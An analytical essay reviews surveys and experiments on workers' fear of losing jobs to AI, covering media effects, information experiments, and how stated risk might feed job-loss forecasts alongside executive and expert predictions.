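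The 2018 answers also look unusual. Nobody that year chose "strongly disagree", although over 12% did in both 2020 and 2023. With thousands of respondents, that is hard to believe if interviewers offered the same choices each time. The share who strongly agreed was 28% in 2017 and 14% in 2018, so the date of the peak depends on which answers are counted.

The 2020 and 2023 surveys are the fairest to compare because their wording was nearly the same. OpenAI released ChatGPT between them, and fear rose only modestly. A larger rise would be likely if headlines alone drove the answers, but the question was about robots, and many people may not have thought of chatbots. AI was also spreading through workplaces at the time, so the rise can't be attributed to the news alone.

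Education and political views were the most consistent predictors of fear, which was higher among people with less schooling and people on the left. Because a person's politics is a poor guide to whether a robot can do their job, the survey probably measured partly a general outlook, as with the Economic Innovation Group's questions in the United States.

### Coverage and job insecurity in Germany

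Garz (2012), in *Job Insecurity Perceptions and Media Coverage of Labor Market Policy*, combined individual survey answers and economic data with an analysis of German news about unemployment and labour market policy, not AI. Germans felt less secure in their jobs in years with more of this coverage. The effect was larger among people who usually feel safe, such as the highly educated and well paid, so different groups' fears became more alike when coverage was heavy.

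Coverage tends to be heavy when the labour market is in trouble or the government is changing benefit rules, and both are good reasons to worry. Garz's economic data help separate the effects of these events on worry from the effect of the coverage, but comparing years provides few cases.

If the result is right, heavy coverage makes workers' answers less useful for telling who is at risk. Suppose office staff put their risk of job loss at 5% and warehouse workers put theirs at 15%, and a year of alarming news raises these answers to 12% and 17% while the real risks stay the same. The gap between the groups halves, so random error in individual answers hides more of it.

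Fear of AI in the United States has recently spread in a similar way. It rose most among people with doctorates, and the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) shows a similar jump among people with professional degrees, from none in 2024 to over 11% in 2025. According to a commentary in Newsday, the University of Michigan's consumer survey also shows that graduates have become the group most worried about losing their jobs. That had happened for a sustained period only once before, after the dot-com crash of the early 2000s.

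A burst of news would have this effect if Garz's finding applies to AI, and so would a technology that actually threatens white-collar work. The dot-com precedent slightly favours the second explanation, because graduates' fears then followed a real collapse in the technology industry.

News may also change expectations too slowly for the effect to show from one month to the next. Garz (2013), in *Unemployment expectations, excessive pessimism, and news coverage*, compared monthly German expectations about unemployment with economic news from 2001 to 2009. He found no short-run link, but repeated coverage had a cumulative effect. In the long run, a negative report affected expectations about as much as a positive one, but negative reports were more common, so people became more pessimistic. A researcher who checks whether fear jumps in the month after a big story about AI layoffs could therefore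 find nothing even if such stories are slowly making workers more afraid.

Garz (2014), in *Good news and bad news*, found that German reports on unemployment between 2001 and 2010 were, on balance, more negative than its actual course, and that the media gave bad news more prominence. Journalists did not seem to be misreading the official figures. This is the best evidence that news can leave people gloomier than events justify. But it concerns national unemployment, and Americans who change their forecast of national unemployment hardly change their estimate of their own risk of job loss.

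### What Americans mention unprompted

Economists at the University of Michigan record the subjects people raise in its consumer survey interviews, which gives a rough measure of how much they are thinking about AI. The university's *Consumer confidence rises for second straight month* (2026) reports that less than 1% mentioned AI in January 2025, but at least 10% did in each of the three months to July 2026. Most of them were talking about economic news they had heard. Some hoped AI would raise productivity and share prices, but negative comments outnumbered positive ones. Nearly a third of consumers mentioned petrol prices, which they generally knew from their own experience.

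Pessimism about jobs came before the interest in AI. The University of Michigan's *Sentiment inches up, consumers remain downbeat* (2025) described expectations in July 2025 as comparable to those in the Great Recession, with consumers seeing an elevated risk of losing their own jobs. In early August, about 62% expected unemployment to rise over the next year, according to Axios' *Job market gloom hasn't been this bad since the Great Recession* (2025). Yet the survey's director, Joanne Hsu, recalls in *What Americans are telling economists about AI, inflation and the economy* (2026) that "virtually no one" was mentioning AI that summer. AI is therefore unlikely to have been the main reason for such widespread pessimism, although news can influence people who don't mention it.

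When mentions of AI did increase, concern about unemployment did not obviously rise with them. In June 2026, 7% of consumers told the University of Michigan (2026) that unemployment was a greater risk than inflation in the year ahead, down from 14% at the start of the year. This is weak evidence, because prices had become a bigger worry after the conflict with Iran began, and people could have grown more afraid of unemployment while still considering inflation the greater risk.

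AI news may have changed what workers think threatens their jobs more than how much they fear losing them. Workers who were already anxious may have heard about AI and come to see it as the most likely threat, which would explain why, in Gallup's polls, worry about technology has risen much more than worry about layoffs.

The Boston Fed's findings on saving also suggest that fear of AI overlaps with other money worries. Dutch workers who feared losing their jobs saved more, but Americans who feared losing theirs to AI were more likely than others to expect to save less. The Boston Fed economists suggest that these workers may already have been short of money or expected to be. Among people who could afford less than the year before, those who also worried about AI were twice as likely to expect to save less.

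### Experiments with dates and percentages

Experiments that randomly assign what people read can separate the effect of news from the effect of the events it reports, which surveys alone can't do.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about AI replacing workers when they are told it could happen sooner (*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). In March 2024 they assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with each group given a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The control group read no date. Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, and rated how worried they were.

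Reading any of the three forecasts made people somewhat more worried about technological unemployment, but an earlier date did not worry them more than a later one. The forecasts also hardly changed when people expected jobs to disappear. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly when each date was tested separately, perhaps because it seemed more credible. This does not mean the 2060 forecast is more frightening than the 2026 one, because with about 600 people in each group, a gap of five percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

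For *Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aoki, Park and colleagues asked full-time employees in May and June 2024 what share of current jobs generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years. The question was about "society in general", not the respondent's own work. Some respondents then read that a well-known study put the share at 14%, others read a figure of 47%, and everyone answered again. The analysis covers 2,399 Americans and 1,726 Japanese, all in office, technical or creative jobs.

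After reading the figure, about 55% of people in the United States left their one-year estimate unchanged, and 46% left their ten-year estimate unchanged. In Japan, the shares were about 70% and 59%. About a fifth of Americans moved their one-year estimate away from the figure.

In Aoki and colleagues' regression results, people revised their estimates by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 percentage points for every point by which the figure they read exceeded their first estimate. The paper's text gives a far larger range, 3 to 10 points. The table uses the regression results to show how far apart two people with the same first estimate would end up if one read 47% and the other read 14%.

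| Period | Median first estimate | Later difference, Japan | Later difference, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 years | 20% | 2.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 years | 30% | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |

The two figures were 33 points apart, so even for the ten-year estimate, people moved only about a tenth of the way or less.

The first estimates may help explain why Menon and Zhang's dates made so little difference. If generative AI replaced 10% of the remaining jobs every year, it would replace 41% in five years and 65% in ten. The typical estimates were 20% for five years and 30% for ten, so people seem to adjust only partly for the length of the period.

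Americans who used generative AI privately, worked in engineering or had high incomes revised their estimates less than others did. Garz found that news affects well-paid people most, but that may be because well-paid Germans followed the news more closely, whereas Aoki and colleagues showed everyone the same sentence.

The figures in this experiment came from studies of how many jobs are exposed to automation, not from forecasts of job losses, and the 47% estimate is older than ChatGPT. Aoki and colleagues wrote "replaced" because they thought respondents would interpret "exposed" in different ways. People who revised their estimates towards 47% therefore moved towards a prediction that the original study had not made. A journalist who turns an exposure score into a number of lost jobs would mislead readers in the same way.

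In the United States, information about jobs in general did affect what people expected for their own. Those who came to expect more replacement also expected weaker short-term demand for their present job, especially if they were highly educated. Demand for a job can fall without the worker losing it, so this is not the same as a change in workers' stated risk of job loss.

### Telling workers about their own occupation

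Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, gave workers more personal information. In March and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, they surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 who were working or looking for work. They asked each person for the percent chance that they would lose their job, or not find one, because of "automation, robots and artificial intelligence" within ten years. The average answer was 35%. About 18% answered 0, and 38% answered above 50%.

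Less educated workers were more afraid. People who had not finished high school put their risk at 56% on average, compared with 32% for graduates. Workers in food preparation put it at 47%, and those in community and social services at just over 20%. Younger workers were more afraid than older ones, especially among the highest earners. In the top tenth of earners, those under 40 put their risk at nearly 50%, compared with below 30% for older workers.

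By 2026, white-collar workers in Jacobs's four-country survey were more afraid of AI than manual workers were. The questions and countries differ from those in earlier surveys, but the change fits what generative AI can do, since it can do more office work than kitchen work. News about AI changed in the same way, so we can't tell from this shift whether workers were responding to the technology or to the coverage.

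At a constant rate, a 35% risk over ten years is about 8% over two years. In 2026, Hartley and colleagues' respondents gave an average of 20% for a two-year period. Fear may have more than doubled between the two surveys, but if people adjust only partly for the length of the period, much of the difference could come from the different periods used in the questions.

After asking respondents for the chance of job loss, Golin and Rauh showed half of them a figure for their occupation. The figure appeared next to the person's own answer, in red if it was higher and in green if it was lower. Some people were told that it came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, and others that it came from people in similar jobs. The stated source made no reliable difference to the results.

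The figure was the average answer that workers in the same occupation had given to a similar survey in May 2020. Because it was based on other people's guesses, the experiment can't show whether information makes fear more accurate. The averages were also not very consistent over time, with a correlation of only 0.35 between 2020 and 2022 across narrowly defined occupations.

Golin and Rauh then measured workers' political views and plans, but not whether they revised their estimated chance of job loss. They estimate that when the figure was 100 percentage points above a worker's own answer, the worker favoured an average income tax 1.9 points higher and was 6.6 points more likely to intend to join a union and 5.1 points more likely to plan not to vote. Support for a universal basic income and for help for the poor also rose, but plans to retrain or change occupation did not.

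Bad news had more effect than good news. Workers who saw a figure at least 50 points above their own answer favoured an income tax 4 points higher than people who saw no figure, and their stated chance of joining a union was 9.3 points higher. Good news changed little, except that very good news reduced support for government help.

These effects are small compared with the differences among workers who saw no figure. Those with no fear of automation favoured an average income tax below 15%, while those certain of losing their job favoured about a third. Seeing the figure may have done little to change what workers believed. Alternatively, most of the difference in tax preferences may be unrelated to automation, which could happen if some people give high answers to any question about percentages. Golin and Rauh would have needed to ask about job loss a second time to tell these explanations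 apart.

### Why the experiments disagree

Other experiments have both raised and lowered fear. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that most people in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Reading about research on automation reduced these concerns, though the response depended on people's prior beliefs. Golin and Rauh, describing an earlier version of the study, say the message was that automation has no net effect on total employment.

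*Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace*, a preprint, tests the effect of stories rather than statistics. In its experiment with 314 people, stories that emphasised AI's control over humans made participants more anxious about being replaced. The effect depended on how useful they thought AI was, but not on how easy they thought it was to use. The paper's separate survey of 1,189 people also found more anxiety among those who saw AI as being in control, although a survey can't show whether that view or the anxiety came first.

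| Experiment | What people learned | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | AI could replace many workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Worry and expected dates | Slightly more worry, whatever the date |
| Aoki and colleagues | AI could replace 14% or 47% of jobs | Expected share of all jobs replaced | Estimates about 1 to 4 points apart |
| Golin and Rauh | Other workers' average guess for the same occupation | Political views and career plans | More support for redistribution, no change in plans to retrain |
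| Arntz and colleagues | Research on automation and jobs | Concern about automation | Less concern |
| *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* | Stories of AI in control of humans | Anxiety about replacement | More anxiety |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. A news story can make someone more anxious without changing how likely they think they are to lose their job. Golin and Rauh cite a 2022 experiment by Colombe Ladreit in which information about the whole economy changed how much automation people expected overall, but not the risk they saw for their own occupation. Ladreit's result bears most directly on job-loss expectations, and it suggests that general news has little effect on them.

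The experiments may still understate the effect of news. Each participant reads one message, usually from an unnamed study, while a newspaper reader may see similar claims every week for years. If repeated reports add up, as Garz found in Germany, a single message will have only a small part of their total effect. By 2024, many participants had probably already heard predictions about AI and jobs, so they learned little from another.

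### When the news is right

Even if news makes workers more afraid, it may be accurate. The mass layoffs that six Californian employers linked to AI showed up in unemployment claims, and in Du and colleagues' model, the job news people had heard helped predict job losses.

News reports can give the wrong cause for real layoffs. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) describes "AI washing", in which executives credit AI for job cuts that have other causes, partly because investors often react well. It cites OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as acknowledging that technology executives frequently do this. Suppose a marketer reads that several firms have replaced their marketing teams with AI, when the firms actually cut those jobs because they had lost customers. If she raises her estimates in response, her survey answer about losing her job for any reason will become more accurate,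 but her answer about losing it to AI will become less accurate.

Coverage may also lead workers who rely on the news to worry too much about dismissal and too little about how hard it would be to find another job. The same paper argues that AI has affected jobs mainly through a freeze in hiring, and cites a 14% fall in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 find work. A mass layoff is a more obvious news story than a job that an employer never advertises.

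Employers follow news about AI too, and may act on it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* attributes public perception largely to negative coverage, but notes that hiring depends on both what AI can do now and what employers expect it to do in future. If managers leave posts empty because they have read that AI will soon do the work, the coverage helps cause the job losses it predicts. Workers who read the same reports would be right to expect fewer jobs, even if AI never did the work. But their answers would give a forecaster no information that wasn't already in the news.

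## What workers' answers can add to a forecast

To turn a poll about AI into a forecast of job losses, a forecaster needs to know how much workers' actual risk rises with the risk they state. Nobody has yet followed up workers who gave a percent chance of losing their job to AI, so the only available estimates come from panel surveys about job loss from any cause. In those surveys, for each 10-percentage-point increase in stated risk, the actual risk of involuntary job loss within one year rises by between about 0.8 points (among older Americans) and 1.8 points (among Australians).

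### A worked conversion

Hartley and colleagues found a gap of five percentage points between the more and less exposed halves of occupations in workers' stated risk of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Multiplying this gap by the lowest and highest of these one-year slopes gives the difference in actual job loss that a forecaster should expect:

5 × 0.08 = 0.4 percentage points

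5 × 0.18 = 0.9 percentage points

Four to nine more workers per 1,000 would lose their jobs in the more exposed half than in the less exposed half. That difference is small compared with the roughly 60 per 1,000 older American employees who lose their jobs involuntarily over two years anyway.

The calculation assumes that fear of AI is as informative as fear of job loss in general. Companies attributed about 5,000 layoffs a month to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. At that pace, about 120,000 people would lose their jobs to AI in two years. Even if all of them worked in the more exposed half of occupations, the gap would be about 0.15 points. At the record pace of May 2026, it could reach 1.2 points. The gap would therefore reach 0.4 to 0.9 points only if AI layoffs ran well above their average so far, or if companies left many of them unreported.

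The slopes also come from questions about one year, while Hartley and colleagues asked about two. More workers lose jobs over a longer period, but they can foresee less of what happens in the second year. In Hendren's data, workers' answers predicted job loss in the second year about half as well as in the first. Adding the second year might therefore raise the slopes by half, which would bring the implied gap to between 0.6 and 1.4 points. The German panel, which also asked about two years, suggests a similar slope. Job loss there rose by 19 points between answers of 0 and 90, or about 0.21 points for each point of stated risk.

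The least secure assumption is that a slope measured between individuals also applies to occupations. Random errors in people's answers flatten the slope between individuals, and averaging many answers cancels those errors. If the averages were otherwise correct, the slope between occupations would be 1 and the true gap would be the full five points. But averaging doesn't cancel an error that everyone in an occupation shares. If office workers have all read that AI will replace them, their average could be five points higher without any difference in risk. Hendren's slope is especially unsuitable because he controlled for occupation, which removes the differences between occupations that this conversion uses.

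| Assumption about the slope | Slope | Implied gap in job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations differ only in shared errors | 0 | 0 points |
| Same as among older Americans, one year | 0.08 | 0.4 points |
| Same as among Australians, one year | 0.18 | 0.9 points |
| Same as among Germans, two years | 0.21 | 1.1 points |
| Occupational averages are correct | 1 | 5 points |

Employment data can't yet show which row is right. A gap of 0.4 to 0.9 points over two years is 0.02 to 0.04 points a month, and the margin of error in Hartley and colleagues' comparison of the most and least exposed occupations is at least ten times as large.

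The slopes are better suited to comparing people in the same occupation. If one copywriter puts her risk at 5% and another puts hers at 50%, the slopes imply that their actual risks differ by about 4 to 8 percentage points. This still assumes that fear of AI predicts job loss as well as other job fears do, but it doesn't assume that a slope between individuals also applies between occupations.

### Why the national average is different

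The same slopes can't be used to predict how much job loss will change when the average answer changes from one year to the next. In the equation U = α + βZ, the slope β describes how workers differ from one another, and the constant α, which is the risk of someone who answers 0, can change from year to year. Suppose the average stated risk of losing a job to AI rises from 20% to 30% next year. Multiplying the ten-point rise by the slopes gives a rise in job loss of 0.8 to 1.8 points, which assumes that α stays the same. If everybody raises their answer by ten points after reading the same story, α falls and job loss doesn't change. If a recession raises everybody's risk before they notice, α rises.

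When the pandemic began, Americans' average stated risk of losing their jobs rose by 7.5 percentage points. Applying the slopes to that increase would have predicted a rise of 0.6 to 1.4 points in job loss, but the actual three-month rate rose by more than 13 points.

For the same reason, a forecaster can't multiply the current average answer of 20% by the slopes and predict that 1.6% to 3.6% of workers will lose their jobs to AI. That calculation assumes that workers who answer 0 never lose their jobs to AI. In the panel surveys, about 2% to 6% of those who answered 0 lost their jobs for one reason or another, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI.

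A forecaster would need to estimate a separate slope for the average from many years of answers and job losses. The series on AI are far too short for that. Even a longer series from the Boston Fed would not provide a stated probability to convert, because its question is about worry.

### What executives expect

Employees often don't know which jobs their firm's executives plan to cut or leave unfilled. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Over 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years. Over the next three years, 63% expected no effect and 26% expected AI to reduce employment.

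On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years. The expected reduction was 1.2% in the United States and 1.4% in Britain, up from 0.8% in Britain in early 2025. British firms that expected a reduction thought about two-thirds of it would come from hiring fewer people. If the same is true of American firms, only about 0.4% of American jobs would be lost because more people leave or are dismissed. American workers, on average, put the risk of losing their jobs at 20% over two years.

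The two figures measure slightly different things. A bank that dismisses 50 clerks and hires 50 engineers can report no change in employment, although 50 people have lost their jobs. The executives also chose from five broad answers, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every reduction of more than 5% as 7.5%. If the 8% of firms that expect such large cuts each reduced their staff by 20%, the average reduction would be about 1.7% instead of 0.7%, which is still far below what workers fear.

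Executives' forecasts of their firms' total employment have been checked against outcomes, unlike workers' fears of AI. Yotzov and colleagues compared about 40,700 of these forecasts with what happened a year later. When a firm expected employment growth ten percentage points higher than another firm did, its actual growth was 4.7 points higher. They consider this accurate, though the differences executives predicted were about twice as large as the actual ones. The slope is steeper than those for workers' answers, but executives are partly forecasting their own decisions.

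That record does not show how well executives can predict the effect of AI. Their AI forecasts cover three years instead of one. Nobody can observe how many people each firm would have employed without AI, so even in 2029 researchers will have to estimate the effect before they can score the forecasts.

Yotzov and colleagues also put the employment question to about 3,000 American employees, who on average expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years. That expectation is hard to reconcile with a belief that a fifth of workers will lose their jobs to AI within two years, unless employers hire even more people to do other work.

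The difference in scales may explain part of the contradiction. When workers' true expectations are near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 100%, careless answers raise the average, but on a scale from a large reduction to a large increase, careless answers in opposite directions cancel out. The average fear of 20% may therefore reflect the form of the question more than a poll report would suggest.

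Executives' expectations may have become more negative since Yotzov and colleagues' survey. The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026) reports that 52% of British finance chiefs surveyed by Deloitte expected to reduce staff because of AI. But Deloitte's survey covers mainly large companies, and larger firms also expected bigger cuts in Yotzov and colleagues' data. The share of firms that expect cuts doesn't show how many jobs they expect to cut. If half of all firms each cut 1% of their staff, employment would fall by about 0.5%.

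Few British firms had cut staff because of AI by the start of the year. Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, cites an official survey in which 23% of firms used AI and 4% of those, or less than 1% of all firms, had reduced their workforce because of it.

### Economists and superforecasters

Executives know little about what will happen outside their own firms, such as how many jobs new companies will create. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast outcomes for the whole American economy. Their panel included 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants received historical data and took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

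They forecast the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It was 62% in February 2026. The last column of the table gives the forecasts for rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance.

| Median forecast of participation | 2030 | 2050 | 2050, after rapid progress |
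|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 58.3% | 55% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 62% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 62% | 60% | 57.7% |

Part of the decline would come from an ageing population. Karger and colleagues estimate the effect of AI by comparing economists' forecasts for rapid and slow progress, which differ by 4.2 points in 2050. They equate this difference to about 10 million lost jobs. By comparison, if workers' average fear were correct, about 32 million Americans would lose their jobs to AI within two years.

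Both figures could be right, because someone who loses a job and looks for another still counts as part of the labour force. A wave of layoffs followed by quick rehiring would hardly change the participation rate. The expert forecasts are therefore more useful for judging whether AI will leave people permanently out of work than for judging how many it will displace.

Nobody can yet say how accurate these forecasts are, because the earliest are for 2030. Most of the superforecasters earned the title in a tournament on geopolitical questions, where the best participants stayed accurate over several years. That record is good evidence that they weigh information well, but not that they can predict how a new technology will affect jobs.

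Experts also disagree a good deal with each other. Karger and colleagues find that most of this disagreement is about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it will arrive. A quarterly survey of over 100 economists and labour market experts for Indeed Hiring Lab also found that they largely agreed about near-term unemployment but were divided on AI.

*Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gives an example of each view. One professional forecaster, Ľuboš Saloky, expects employment to be about 11% lower by 2035. Another, Patrick Molgaard, thinks displacement may be slower than AI's abilities suggest, and points out that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve after their work became effectively obsolete. That is a fall of about 24% every two years. For workers' average fear to come true, AI would have to eliminate jobs across the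 whole economy almost that fast.

### Exposure scores

An exposure score covers every task in an occupation, including tasks for which a particular worker has never tried AI. It also covers jobs that students hope to get, which a survey of employed people cannot do. But it gives the same rating to a copywriter whose employer is growing and one whose employer is about to close.

Hartley and colleagues compared exposure scores with the use of generative AI and found that more exposed occupational groups use it more, with a slope of 0.55. Managers use it more than their score predicts, and office and administrative staff use it less, possibly because of workplace rules.

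The scores have been less successful at predicting job loss. Exposed occupations did not have detectably more layoffs up to late 2025, although young people's employment in them fell. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025) found that the most exposed workers were the least likely to have left the labour force a year later. That may only reflect their education or age, but the rate at which they left had been roughly flat since 2022, so AI did not seem to be pushing them out of work.

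Economists' forecasts for occupations are also unrelated to exposure scores. Karger and colleagues asked each participant to rank ten broad occupational groups by how much employment would change between 2025 and 2030. Economists were most likely to expect growth among care, health and personal service workers, and decline among clerks, machine operators and assemblers. The ranking hardly changed when they assumed rapid AI progress. This doesn't show that the scores are wrong, because employment depends on much besides AI and few economists rated each group. But anyone who uses exposure scores alone to predict which occupations will shrink will disagree with these economists.

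| Source of forecast | Information that workers often lack | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Plans for hiring, investment and cuts | Useful for total employment a year ahead, untested for AI |
| Exposure scores | What AI can do across all of an occupation's tasks | Predict AI use, but not layoffs up to late 2025 |
| Economists and AI experts | Effects across the economy and the history of earlier technologies | First forecasts in this survey fall due in 2030 |
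| Superforecasters | Practice in weighing evidence | Accurate mainly on geopolitics, untested for AI and jobs |

Workers' own answers have been tested as predictors of job loss from any cause, but not of job loss from AI. Unlike the other sources, workers' answers can differ between two people with the same occupation and employer. A forecaster could therefore take the likely number of job losses from executives and experts, and use workers' answers to estimate who is most at risk.

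### When workers act on their fear

Workers who expect to lose their jobs may act in ways that affect whether they lose them. In *How do workers react to increased job loss fears?*, Bachmann and Klauser find that Germans whose fears increased became more likely to change jobs and occupations, but no more likely to take part in training. Similarly, Golin and Rauh find that showing Americans a more alarming figure for their occupation did not make them plan to retrain.

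When workers leave before they can be dismissed, their accurate fears can look wrong. Suppose a firm plans to cut ten of its 100 jobs, and ten workers correctly expect to lose theirs. If six of them find work elsewhere first, the firm needs to dismiss only four. A panel survey will then count six of the workers as mistaken, although all ten were right about the firm's plans. In Australia, early quitting explained less than a tenth of the amount by which workers overstated their risk, so the effect on past surveys was probably small. It could be larger for AI if workers have years of warning.

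Changing employers protects a worker only if the risk is specific to the firm. A programmer who leaves a failing company may be safe at the next one, but if AI can replace programmers, she will remain at risk until she changes occupation. A forecaster who interviews her again should therefore ask what work she does now, as well as whether she has a job.

Workers can also leave in ways that a question about job loss doesn't capture. Bachmann and Klauser find that Germans more exposed to competition from imports were more afraid of losing their jobs, while those more exposed to robots were slightly less afraid. According to *Training or Retiring?*, a summary of a 2025 German study, robots led manufacturing workers to retire early instead of becoming unemployed. Workers exposed to robots may have been right not to fear dismissal, even though robots shortened their careers.

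Fear of losing a job may affect how people work while they still have it. Miele (2024) finds in *The Mental Health and Labor Market Effects of Anticipating Job Loss* that British workers' expectations of job loss rise sharply before their jobs end, and that this rise increases their mental distress. Penrose and La Cava suggested that frightened workers might save their jobs by working harder. Distress could instead put their jobs at risk if it makes them work less well, but Miele's result does not show whether it affects who is dismissed.

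Some workers respond to a threat to their occupation by committing to it further. In *How Do Workers Perceive the Risks from Automation*, a survey of truck drivers, those most concerned about automation were also the most likely to say they intended to reinvest in trucking. This pattern did not hold among the drivers who knew best how little community college costs. The researchers suggest that drivers who overestimate the cost of retraining may stay in trucking even when leaving would be better for them.

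The researchers think that even drivers who know that retraining at a college is cheap may not switch occupations if they expect automation to remove some drivers while wages keep rising for the rest. These drivers would be risking their jobs for the chance of higher wages. The survey measured intentions, so drivers who plan to stay may still leave. If they do stay, many of the most worried will still be driving trucks when automation arrives, and their fears will predict displacement better than those of workers who leave in time.
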